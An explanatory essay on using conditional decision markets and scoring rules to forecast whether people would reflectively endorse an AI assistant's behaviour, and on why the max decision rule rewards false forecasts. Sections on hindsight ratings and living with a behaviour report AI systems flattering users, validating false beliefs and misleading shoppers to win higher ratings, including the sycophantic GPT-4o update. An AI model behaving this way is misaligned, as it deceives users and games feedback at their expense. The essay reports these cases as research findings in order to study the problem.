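# Decision markets on reflective endorsement when only the chosen option is ever judged

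## Choosing an AI's behaviour by forecasting what people would endorse

A decision market is a set of betting markets used to inform a choice. Each market covers one option and produces a forecast of what would happen if the decision-maker chose it. The decision-maker reads the forecasts, chooses an option, and later pays the forecasters according to what happened. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in the 1990s for questions of public policy, such as whether gun control would reduce crime. They could also help decide how an AI system should behave. Forecasters would then bet on whether people would approve of a behaviour after living with it and thinking it over.

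In a decision market, unlike an ordinary prediction market, only the option the decision-maker takes produces an outcome, so nobody can check the forecasts about the others. How much harm this does, and what can fix it, depends on what the forecasters predict and how the decision-maker pays them.

### Why aim at endorsement at all

An alignment target is whatever developers want an AI system's behaviour to track, such as a person's instructions or her welfare. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several candidates in 2020, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) repeats his list: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what a person's choices suggest she wants), informed preferences (roughly, what she would want with better information and fewer errors of judgement), interest or well-being, and values. These can differ even for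 a single request. If someone asks an assistant to cancel all her meetings, her instruction may not match her intention, and following either may not be good for her.

Much current practice comes close to following revealed preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against this approach, under which a system aligned to one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and a system aligned to many should do the same for their aggregate preferences. In deployed products this often means giving users what their clicks suggest they want, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that this is not enough. *Position* (2024), a survey of the alignment literature, gives the standard objections. People want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how other people should behave, and it is not obvious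 that a system serving them should satisfy those. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so a person with few prospects may have learned to want little.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add an objection specific to AI. On their reading of the psychological evidence, preferences are layered (a momentary urge can conflict with a long-held commitment), they change over time, and people partly construct them through interaction with their surroundings, including any assistant they use daily. The assistant therefore helps form the wants it then satisfies, and a system that made its users want more of what it already supplied would score very well on revealed preference.

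One response is to aim at reflective endorsement, the approval a person would give to a behaviour after time, information and thought, rather than at what she asks for now. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already applies this standard to users' dependence on its product. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes acceptable reliance as the kind that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, one person who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, while another who sends the same request may have said that she wants to become a better programmer. The right response could differ between them.

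People can still be influenced when they reflect, though. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Most people's views on how an AI assistant should behave are probably weak and uncertain, so some of their approval of a behaviour after six months may be a result of the exposure itself. The most one can claim for endorsement seems to be that it is harder to game than clicks.

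It also has a practical drawback. A request is available at the moment of choice, whereas considered approval lies in the future, and in only one of several possible futures. Somebody has to predict it. Three terms will make the prediction precise:

- An **option** is one of the policies or AI behaviours among which a choice is to be made.
- The **verdict** on an option is the observed yes or no of a named panel, after a stated period of reflection, once the decision-maker has adopted that option.
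- An **endorsement forecast** is a probability that the verdict on an option would be yes if the decision-maker adopted it.

Hanson's blog post *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* discusses an earlier scheme for betting on later verdicts. The scheme would replace votes in a legislature with market predictions of how randomly selected individual legislators would judge the matter at some future date. Hanson was not optimistic, arguing that voters with little reason to pay attention are nearly as prone to misconceptions in hindsight as in foresight, and that a legislator who panders to them will pass the misconceptions on. Similarly, a panel can approve of a behaviour because it has misunderstood what the behaviour did, and an accurate forecast of its verdict will include the misunderstanding. Careful choice of the panel and of what it sees should reduce this problem, but better forecasting cannot.

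### Bets that count only if the option goes ahead

People can bet on what would happen under an option that may never be taken if the bets are void when it isn't taken. Hanson's *Policy Markets* (April 1996) gives the example of whether the United States would go to war if voters re-elected President Clinton. People bet on war, and if Clinton loses, everyone gets their stake back. Since the bet matters only if he wins, sensible bettors consider how likely war is in that case, and the market's odds become an estimate of that conditional probability. A second market, void if Clinton wins, estimates the probability of war if he loses. The difference between the two prices indicates whether war is more or less likely if he is re-elected.

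Hanson also described a version that doesn't require cancelling any trades. Traders exchange claims that each pay $1 if a particular combination of events occurs. Suppose traders pay $0.50 for a claim that pays $1 if a firm adopts option A, and $0.40 for a claim that pays $1 if the firm adopts A and the panel then says yes. Dividing the second price by the first gives 0.80, the market's probability of a yes verdict given that the firm adopts A.

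By the time of a talk in October 1999, this had become a general proposal under its current name. In *Decision Markets*, Hanson (1999) paired choices with measurable outcomes, such as who becomes president with war deaths, school vouchers with test scores, and who runs a company with its stock price. He hoped that the public would come to defer to the prices and that politicians would have to follow, at least in part. In his retrospective, *My Best Idea* (2026), he traces the proposal to two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at pooling information and that information is most valuable when it bears on a specific decision. He also concedes that organisations willing to try decision markets were hard to find, and that trials have begun only in the last few years.

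Conditional markets themselves are older than those trials. In 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets ran markets on each party's vote share, conditional on who became the Republican nominee. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) describes these markets and shows how a party could have used the prices as advice.

The case for trusting such prices rests largely on the decent record of ordinary prediction markets. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) cites a comparison in which the Iowa market came closer than concurrent opinion polls in 451 of 596 cases, and another in which internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the official sales forecasts in 6 of 8. All of those questions got an answer regardless of what the market predicted. The results are therefore good evidence that markets can pool what people know, but much weaker evidence about a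 market whose own prices determine which of its questions get an answer.

### Paying people to state what they believe

A panel's verdict on an AI's behaviour is unlikely to attract many speculators, so whoever wants the forecasts will probably have to pay for them. The payment rule matters because it can encourage forecasters to misstate their beliefs. Write *o* for the outcome, 1 for a yes verdict and 0 for a no, and *p* for the probability that a forecaster states. A rule that pays 1 minus the distance between *o* and *p* rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes that the chance of a yes is 0.80 expects to receive 0.68 if she states 0.80 and 0.80 if she states 1.

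Squaring the distance fixes the problem. The quadratic score is

1 − (*o* − *p*)²

and a forecaster who believes that the chance of a yes is *q* has an expected score of

*q*[1 − (1 − *p*)²] + (1 − *q*)[1 − *p*²]
= 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

Her statement *p* appears only in the last term, which lowers her expected payment unless *p* = *q*. With a belief of 0.80, she now expects 0.84 from stating 0.80 and only 0.80 from stating 1. A payment rule is called a strictly proper scoring rule if stating one's true probability is the only way to maximise one's expected score. Brier published the quadratic rule in 1950. Other strictly proper rules include a logarithmic rule that Good published in 1952.

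The property assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected payment, which means that she is not averse to risk and has no other stake in the verdict.

A scoring rule scores each forecaster separately, so a sponsor who gets ten different numbers from ten forecasters has to combine them and pay all ten. Hanson's market scoring rule solves both problems by using one public forecast that anyone may change. Once the outcome is known, a forecaster who moved it from *p*₀ to *p*₁ receives the score of *p*₁ minus the score of *p*₀, or pays the difference if her change made the forecast worse. She cannot alter her predecessor's forecast, so subtracting its score does not affect which number is best for her to state, and honesty remains optimal. Someone who agrees with the current forecast has nothing to gain by changing it.

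The rule is also cheap to run. Each forecaster starts from the previous forecaster's final forecast, so the intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the sponsor's total cost is the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first, however many people took part.

The guarantee of honesty covers each forecast only in isolation. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, note that a forecaster who plans to return may state something false, let others follow her, and profit later from correcting them. That can happen in any prediction market, whereas the problem particular to decision markets arises even for someone who forecasts only once.

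### An assistant that asks first, or reports afterwards

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that handles correspondence and bookings. The company must decide how the assistant behaves when it could act on the user's behalf, and it wants the behaviour that users would endorse. It opens a market for each of two options, and both markets use the quadratic score and the market scoring rule.

| Option | What the assistant does | True chance of a yes verdict | Opening forecast |
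|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks before acting | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | Acts, then reports afterwards | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The true chance for each option is the one an ideally informed observer would state if the company simply imposed that option. Nobody at the company knows these chances. The opening forecast for A is exactly right, but the one for B is far too low, perhaps because people expect an assistant that acts unasked to be more annoying than it is. A is slightly better than B.

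Now suppose a forecaster knows both true chances. She has nothing to correct in A's market, but in B's market she can move the forecast from 0.20 to 0.75. If the company then adopts B, she receives 0.9375 − 0.36 = 0.5775 if the panel says yes and loses 0.5225 if it says no, for an expected gain of 0.3025.

All of that depends on the company adopting B. If it adopts A, only A is judged, the bets on B become void, and her correction earns nothing, even if it was right. Chen and colleagues call such forecasts "unscored counterfactuals". The company also learns only whether its users endorse the behaviour it adopted, not whether they would have endorsed the one it passed over.

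This creates two problems. First, the forecasts influence which option the company takes, and therefore which forecasts earn money, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by misreporting. Second, even an honest forecast can estimate the wrong probability. The company wants to know how likely a yes would be if it imposed B. A bet on B that is void unless the company adopts B instead estimates how likely a yes is *given that the company adopted B*, and the adoption may itself be evidence about the answer. Hanson warned in 1999 of trouble when the decision-maker knows more than the traders.

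Both problems come from betting on an option the company may never take, but fixing one leaves the other in place. If the company paid every forecaster a flat fee and all of them were honest, nobody would have a reason to lie. But if the company also had private test results, an honest forecast for B would still include a guess at what those results must have shown for the company to adopt it. If instead the company had no private information and chose on the forecasts alone, the honest forecast would be the useful one. But the forecaster who knew about B would still collect her expected 0.3025 only if A lost, which would give her a reason to lie.

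## Deciding what the forecast is about and which options can get a verdict

The forecaster in the example stood to earn nothing from her correction because the company had asked for a verdict that only adoption could produce. People can judge an AI behaviour from a description, after seeing what it led to, or after living with it. Only the last, when it follows adoption, is a verdict as defined above. The company could have asked for one of the other two as a substitute, since both are easier to collect and can cover more of the options.

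| When people judge | Which options they can judge |
|---|---|
| From a description or sample | All of them |
| After seeing the consequences | Any that someone can simulate or try on a small scale |
| After living with the behaviour | Any that a separate group can try for long enough; failing that, only the one adopted |

### Judging from a description

A company can describe A and B to a panel this week and get a yes or no on each, so ordinary scoring works. If the chance that the panel approves of B's description is also 0.75, the forecaster who moves B's forecast from 0.20 to 0.75 expects to gain 0.3025 whichever option the company later chooses. But the company has to poll the panel on every option. If it shows the panel only the best-looking one to save money, forecasts on the others again can't be scored.

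OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of roughly this kind. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and ranked four responses to each. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

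Participants had also rated criteria that a good response should meet. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used those criteria to predict which responses people would prefer, then tested the predictions on 140 of the prompts. The test used an existing response and two rewrites of it for each prompt, and 982 people ranked the three. The response with the higher predicted score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the predicted order matched the crowd's combined order on about three quarters of pairs. Because people ranked every response in the test, a score that was too low was as easy to catch as one that was too high.

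Such surveys mostly leave out the later effects of a rule of behaviour. A reader can see all of a single reply, but not the effects of the millions of replies that a rule produces. OpenAI lists several related limits. Participants judged differences in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and the company did not go back to them with its final proposals. It also notes that finding out whether people support a general change would require asking them about the change itself and its downstream effects.

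Surveys have also asked people about whole procedures for reflection. In one survey of about 1,000 Americans, respondents on average agreed that good social policy comes from democracy, from debate between well-intentioned experts, or from thinking about an issue for a long time. When asked to imagine a much wiser society in which a procedure had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion, they still leaned towards six of the seven procedures. A later survey in the series asked how a powerful AI should get its instructions. Leaving this to the company that built it was unpopular, while having the AI consider many outcomes and pick the best one for society was popular. These results give some support for aiming at reflective judgement at all, but the support is weak, because respondents in the first survey mostly expected the procedures to move towards their own views, and people who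 take surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they see.

### Judging after seeing the consequences

AI developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give responses that people rate highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ratings given straight after a conversation can mislead. Someone who has just received advice rates it partly by how she expects things to turn out, and the advice shaped that expectation. Training on her ratings therefore rewards a model for raising her hopes. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out, and the evaluator sees this before giving a rating.

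Their main test was an online shop. A chatbot knows the features of three products, and a customer who needs one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, has to ask about it. Her benefit is −1 if she buys a product that lacks the feature and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a suitable product, her benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so at most 1. During training, a language model played both customer and judge. In one run with immediate ratings, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit fell to −0.71. With ratings given in hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the average benefit was 0.18.

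Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios and assigned half of them to each chatbot. Participants asked their questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
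|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, the two chatbots' ratings were only 0.05 apart, while individual ratings varied by about a point in either direction. After the outcome, the chatbots were more than a point apart. A forecaster paid on the immediate ratings should have predicted a tie, which would have been accurate but useless for choosing between them.

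The study took participants about five minutes, and the only hindsight they got was one fact about a product. It shows that immediate judgement can fail badly, but gives little evidence about how long people need with an assistant that runs part of their lives before they can judge it well.

In one of the paper's failure cases, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight tells her that only the $950 model does. She buys it, the racks adjust, and nothing she learns afterwards gives her reason to complain, because she never finds out about the cheaper machine. A decision market has the same problem when only the chosen option is judged. Liang and colleagues also trained a version whose judge received the full set of hindsight information, which is easy to supply when someone has a list of every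 product's features.

Simulation could do something similar for the assistant. The company could generate six months of plausible bookings, messages and mistakes under A and under B, and show both to a panel. The simulator need not be excellent: when the researchers replaced theirs with the much smaller model they were training, the benefit to customers fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But product features are easy to simulate. Whether users would tire of being consulted, or come to resent decisions made without them, is close to what the company wants to find out, so a simulator that predicted these reactions would be making another endorsement forecast. It seems safer to simulate only the events and have people judge them.

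### Judging after living with it

A company can also give each option to a separate group of users for a while. Users can then judge every option, even if they have to live with a behaviour before judging it, as long as the trial lasts long enough and the company asks them the right question.

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, shows how a brief trial can go wrong. In April 2025 the company prepared an update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its standard evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and completed the launch on Friday 25 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their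 doubts and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, reproduced in the user forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI itself reversed the update after two days of watching usage and feedback. The test users may well have kept liking it, and their first reaction was normal. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, and their stated likelihood of using the model again was 13% higher.

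More time doesn't necessarily change people's minds. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic group consistently found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt increasingly understood. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. If the difference is real, only a comparison between groups could reveal it, because no participant could know how satisfied the neutral AI would have left her. A panel could live with a behaviour for months and not know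 about such an effect unless somebody told them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Who's in Charge?* They searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, but in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

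What users felt later depended on the harm. In one cluster of about 50 cases, people sent messages drafted or coached by the AI to partners, former partners or relatives, and frequently regretted it at once ("it wasn't me"). In another cluster of about 50, people acted on conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that the AI had validated, and most of them went on believing. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they may have missed a good deal. Still, the contrast is plausible. An angry reply tells the sender that the message was a mistake, whereas someone with a false belief will often interpret what happens next in the light of it. Waiting helps when something happens that the user can recognise as an error. (Adoption may also change the standards by which people judge, which is a separate difficulty.)

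Even with better measurement, trials also miss effects that appear only when nearly every assistant has the behaviour. If a few assistants send messages unasked, recipients will probably assume that the user wrote them, but if all assistants do it, people may stop trusting messages from one another. A trial with a thousand users wouldn't show this. For effects like these, or ones that take longer to appear than any trial the company can run, the company can get a verdict only by adopting the behaviour.

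### When an easier question will do

A description is probably enough when it contains everything the panel would later care about, as with the wording of a refusal. Seeing the consequences is probably enough when they arrive quickly and people can recognise them as good or bad. For the assistant, a two-week trial might show how annoying A's questions are and how often B books the wrong train. It would be less likely to show whether B's users gradually stop checking what it does on their behalf.

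The company can test this on behaviours it has already adopted, by describing them to people who have never used them and comparing their answers with the verdicts of people who have. If both groups rank the behaviours in the same order, descriptions may be enough for similar choices in future. The sample would be small and would contain only behaviours that once looked good enough to adopt, so agreement would be weaker evidence about options that look bad at first, such as B, with its opening forecast of 0.20.

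### A question for the two assistants

Suppose the company decides that it needs the full verdict. The question for option A could read:

> On 1 February 2027 the company will choose its assistant's default behaviour. If it chooses option A, will the panel endorse that choice? Under option A, the assistant asks the user before it sends a message or makes, changes or cancels a booking. In January 2027 an independent polling firm will draw a panel of 1,000 adults at random from those who used the assistant in the previous month. Members stay on the panel even if they stop using the assistant. The panel will live with the chosen behaviour until 31 July 2027, and the company will keep 1,000 other users, also drawn at random, on the old behaviour for comparison. On 1 August the polling firm will send each panel member a record of what the assistant did for them, a comparison of the two groups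 covering errors, complaints and well-being, and a short case for and against the behaviour. On 15 August the firm will ask: "Knowing what you now know, do you endorse the company's decision to adopt this behaviour?" The verdict is yes if more than half of those who answer say yes, and no otherwise. If the company drops option A before 31 July, the panel will still answer this question on 15 August. Forecasts are void if the company does not choose option A on 1 February, even if it adopts option A later.

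The question for option B is identical except that the assistant sends messages and makes, changes or cancels bookings without asking, then reports each action to the user within an hour.

Drawing the panel before the choice means it still includes people who dislike the new behaviour so much that they leave. The comparison group is there to detect effects that users can't see from their own experience, such as the one on social satisfaction.

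A forecast of 0.80 on this question means a four-in-five chance of a majority, not that 80% of users would approve. An option certain to win 55% of the panel should get a forecast of 1, while one with a 0.9 chance of winning 95% and a 0.1 chance of falling short of a majority should get only 0.9. A company that cares about the size of the majority should ask forecasters to predict the share of yes answers instead. The quadratic score works for that too, since a forecaster maximises her expected score by stating the share she expects on average.

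The rule about dropping the option can change which option looks better. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company would have to withdraw B within weeks, after which the panel would certainly say no. B's overall chance of a yes is 0.75, so its chance if it survives is 0.75 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.94. If withdrawal voided the bets, 0.94 would be the honest forecast, and B would look better than A at 0.80 (assuming that A would never be withdrawn). The GPT-4o update lasted only days, so a six-month question with this rule would have paid nobody for predicting the trouble. If the company instead counted every withdrawal as a no, an option withdrawn because of a new law would count as a failure, and anyone who had bet on no would have a reason to campaign for withdrawal.

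The other void condition has to stay, because no wording can produce a verdict on an option the company passed over.

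## Why taking the highest forecast rewards false forecasts

The company now has a question for each option, with opening forecasts of 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. It still needs a decision rule, an announced way of turning the final forecasts into a choice. The obvious one is the max rule, under which the company takes the option with the highest forecast. But under this rule, a well-informed forecaster can sometimes profit by steering the company towards the worse option.

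### Talking an option up

A forecaster who knows that the true chances are 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B earns nothing by correcting the forecast for B to 0.75, because A still has the highest forecast, so A is chosen and B is never judged.

If she instead raises B's forecast to just above 0.80, the company takes B. She then receives the score of 0.80 minus the score of 0.20, which is 0.96 − 0.36 = 0.60 if the panel says yes and 0.36 − 0.96 = −0.60 if it says no. Since the true chance of a yes is 0.75, she expects

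0.75 × 0.60 − 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30.

This is 0.0025 less than the 0.3025 she would have expected for an honest correction if the company had been going to take B anyway, because her forecast overshoots the truth by 0.05. Small errors reduce the payment very little under the quadratic score, and the lie gets her paid for a correction that would otherwise have earned her nothing. The company ends up with a 0.75 chance of a yes instead of 0.80.

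Othman and Sandholm (2010), who first analysed the problem formally in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, give the same example for a market in shares. Each share pays $1 if the option succeeds, its price serves as the forecast, and the price rises linearly as people buy. Their forecaster gains about 0.15, half as much as under the quadratic score, because the price in their market rises twice as fast. Under the quadratic score, moving B from 0.20 to 0.80 amounts to buying 1.2 shares at an average price of 0.50, when each is worth 0.75 to her. In their market, the same move buys only 0.6 shares.

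In an ordinary prediction market, an inflated forecast shouldn't last, because anyone who notices it can earn money by lowering it. Suppose a second forecaster, who also knows the true chances, finds B at just above 0.80. If she lowers it to 0.75, A has the highest forecast again, so the company takes A and her bet on B is void. She neither earns nor loses money by correcting the forecast. She could still do it if she cared about the company's decision, but the first forecaster could then raise it again.

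### Talking the rival down

The forecaster can earn more with a different false forecast. She can raise B's forecast to its true value of 0.75 and lower A's to just below that. The company then chooses B, and her bet on A is void. Since A's was her only false forecast, she keeps the full 0.3025.

However, a later trader can profit by correcting the forecast for A. Raising it from 0.75 back to 0.80 earns that trader an expected 0.0025, because the company then chooses A and pays for the improvement in the forecast. The forecaster who lowered A's forecast loses the same expected amount, and her bet on B is void.

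| What the forecaster does | Option taken if she trades last | Her expected gain if she trades last | Her expected gain if someone then restores the true forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises B to 0.75 | A | 0 | 0 |
| Raises B to just above 0.80 | B | 0.30 | 0 |
| Raises B to 0.75 and lowers A to just below 0.75 | B | 0.3025 | −0.0025 |

Pushing B's forecast too high costs a trader slightly more than pushing A's too low, but it gives later traders no simple way to profit from the error. Pushing A's forecast too low is free only if no informed trader follows.

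Chen and colleagues illustrate talking down with a manager who must hire one of two developers and runs a market on whether each would finish a project on time. The markets give Developer 1 a 60% chance and Developer 2 an 80% chance. An expert believes the right forecasts are 70% and 80%. If she only corrects the forecast for Developer 1, the manager still hires Developer 2 and she earns nothing. If she also pretends that Developer 2 is incompetent and pushes that forecast below 70%, the manager hires Developer 1 and she earns 0.01 under the quadratic score for her ten-point improvement. Talking Developer 1 up to just over 80% wouldn't have worked, because that forecast would be about as far above 70% as the original was below it, and the gain and the loss would cancel.

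The expert's potential earnings depend on how wrong the market was about a candidate, and very little on how good the candidate is. If B's true chance of endorsement were only 0.30, the expert could still expect to make 0.01 by raising B's forecast from 0.20 to 0.30 and pushing A's below it. The company would then choose B over A, which had a 0.80 chance of endorsement.

Talking down is also hard to detect afterwards. If forecasters regularly talked options up, the company would eventually notice that the options it adopted got fewer yes verdicts than forecast. When they talk a rival down, the forecast for the adopted option is accurate, and the false forecast is about an option that no panel will ever judge. A company that checked its past forecasts against the verdicts would therefore find nothing wrong.

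### How much the pricing rule matters

The example uses the quadratic score, but other scoring rules have the same problem. Chen and colleagues summarise a proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule gives forecasters in a decision market an incentive to be honest under the max rule, even if each considers only the forecast she is making.

If A stays at 0.80 and B's opening forecast stays at 0.20, then as B's true chance approaches 0.80 from below, the exaggeration needed to get B adopted shrinks towards zero. Under any strictly proper rule whose scores change smoothly, the score lost by exaggerating also shrinks towards zero. But the reward for raising B's forecast most of the way from 0.20 doesn't shrink, so at some point it must exceed that loss, even though B is still worse than A.

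How much worse B can be depends on the average price the forecaster pays for her shares as she raises B's forecast. She expects to gain whenever B's true chance is above that average. Under the quadratic score, the average is the midpoint of the old and new forecasts, here 0.50. A forecaster who knew that B's true chance was 0.55 would still expect to gain 0.06 by raising its forecast to 0.80, and the company's chance of a yes would fall by 25 percentage points.

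Logarithmic markets, which pay according to the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, are worse when an option opens at a very low forecast. If the forecaster moves the price from *b* to *a*, her average price per share is

ln[(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)] ÷ ( ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] − ln[*b*/(1 − *b*)] ).

For a move from 0.20 to 0.80, the average is again 0.50. But if B opens at 0.01, the average is only about 0.27, compared with 0.405 under the quadratic score, because a logarithmic market sells many shares while the price is near zero. As the opening forecast approaches zero, the average does too. A trader could then expect to profit by pushing up the forecast for an option with almost no chance of endorsement, provided that the market opened with an even lower forecast. This matters in practice because markets of this kind often use Hanson's logarithmic rule, as do most of the experiments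 described below.

Othman and Sandholm also designed pricing rules to limit the damage. One way is to sell few shares at low prices and many at high ones, which brings a buyer's average price close to the final price. If the number of shares needed to raise the price by one point grew tenfold with every rise of 0.10, the average price on the way from 0.20 to 0.80 would be about 0.757. A forecaster who knows that B's chance is 0.75 would therefore lose money by raising its price to 0.80. In general, nobody could profit by exaggerating an option that was more than about 0.04 worse than its rival.

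With this protection, moving the forecast by a point at 0.80 would take a million times as many shares as at 0.20, so the company would either risk enormous sums on options that look good or pay almost nothing for news about options that look bad. And no pricing rule discourages the last trader from lowering a rival option's forecast to keep it from being chosen, because the bet is then void and the trader loses nothing, whatever the price was.

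### Why no payment rule rewards the truth about every option

A broader result covers all payment rules, not only market-like ones. If the decision rule is deterministic, meaning it leaves nothing to chance, no payment rule can make telling the truth about every option strictly better than any other report.

For example, a single forecaster under the max rule might submit either of two reports. Both give A a chance of 0.80, but one gives B a chance of 0.75 and the other 0.60.

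1. The company takes A after either report. Whatever the payment rule, all it can use is the report, the option taken and that option's verdict, so the payment for each report depends only on what the panel says about A.
2. Imagine one forecaster who believes that B's chance is 0.75 and another who believes that it is 0.60. Both believe that A's chance is 0.80. They therefore expect the same payment as each other from stating 0.75 for B, and the same payment as each other from stating 0.60.
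3. If the truth were strictly best for both, the forecaster who believes 0.75 would have to expect more from stating 0.75, and the forecaster who believes 0.60 would have to expect more from stating 0.60.
4. That is impossible, since they agree about what each statement would pay.

The argument applies to every deterministic rule, not just the max rule, because each one has two reports that lead to the same choice and differ only about an option not taken. For example, with two options, A and B, and three possible forecasts for each, there are nine reports. For a rule to have no such pair, any two reports that lead to A would have to give different forecasts for A, so at most three reports could lead to A, and likewise at most three to B. That would leave at least three reports with no choice.

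Chen and colleagues prove the version for markets, which also covers any randomised rule that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen. The result suggests fixing the problem by giving every option some chance of being chosen and adjusting the payments to match.

On its own, the proof isn't very alarming, because it shows only that a forecaster can be indifferent between the truth and a lie about an option the company passes over, as someone on a flat fee would be. The company could tolerate a careless forecast for B if the forecasts still led it to the best option and told it how good that option was. Chen and Kash (2011) define this weaker standard in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. Under a "quasi-strictly proper" rule, honesty is never worse for the forecaster than lying, and it is strictly better than any report that misstates the chances for an option the report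 might lead the decision-maker to take. Othman and Sandholm found a payment rule of this kind for a single adviser under the max rule.

A market can't meet even the weaker standard, because it pays each forecaster for improving on her predecessors' forecasts. If their forecast for A is exactly right and their forecast for B is far too low, she can earn money only by correcting the forecast for B, so she will want the company to take B. A single adviser has no predecessors, so a sponsor can design her payment to rise with the quality of the option she recommends.

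### What the argument assumes about forecasters

Chen and Kash assume that the forecaster is risk-neutral and cares about the decision-maker's choice only as it affects her payment. The calculations above also assume that she trades last, or at least that nobody with useful information trades after her.

Risk aversion somewhat weakens the temptation to misreport. Raising B's forecast means winning or losing 0.60, while honesty guarantees zero, so a cautious person may prefer to be honest. But she can make a smaller bet. If she raises B only to 0.40 and lowers A to just below that, she wins 0.28 on a yes and loses 0.12 on a no, for an expected gain of 0.18.

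She lies even though she is assumed not to care which option the company chooses. Some real forecasters will care. A firm that sells software for assistants that act unasked would like the company to adopt B, and could afford to lose money on its forecasts. In an ordinary market, other traders would correct those forecasts to profit from the firm's losses, but under the max rule they would earn nothing by doing so.

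In an ordinary market, the final trader does best by stating what she believes, because there are no later traders to mislead. Under the max rule, she has the most control over which option is chosen, and she runs less risk than earlier traders when she understates an option's forecast.

### Whether people do it

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested whether people would exploit these incentives. In their online experiments, a computer's goal was to draw a black ball from one of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. Participants knew how many black balls each urn contained and traded in a separate logarithmic market for each urn. The computer then chose an urn, drew a ball and voided the bets on the other urn.

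The researchers made lying as easy as they could. They excluded nearly half of the potential participants for failing a test on the rules, and the trading page displayed the expected payout in each market. On average, manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty. Each participant played eight rounds under one of four rules: the computer drew from both urns, chose one at random, chose the higher-priced one, or chose one at random with better odds for the higher-priced urn.

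In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone. When lying would have paid, the combined pricing error in the two markets was about 33 points if the computer drew from both urns and about 6 points larger under the two rules that used prices. When lying would not have paid, the error did not differ significantly between the rules. Manipulators mostly lowered the price of the better urn, which fits the theory, since no later trader could raise it again.

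| How the computer chose | Worse urn had the higher final price | Computer drew from the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| Drew from both | 17.4% | Does not apply |
| At random | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| At random, favouring the higher price | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

The effect on decisions was small. The wrong urn came out ahead in 17% to 19% of cases when participants had no reason to lie, and the max rule raised that by only three or four percentage points. Many people seem to habitually push a price towards what they believe. The researchers knew exactly how to manipulate these markets, yet they report being tempted to trade honestly in their own trial runs.

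Teschner and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker does better with the max rule than with a randomised one, because randomising caused many more wrong draws and didn't reduce lying. That conclusion seems too strong. The randomised rule in the experiment chose the worse urn in 40% of cases, and a rule that departed from the prices less often would have caused fewer wrong draws. They also don't mention adjusting the payments for each urn's chance of being chosen. The solution that theorists propose needs both that adjustment and randomness, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it works.

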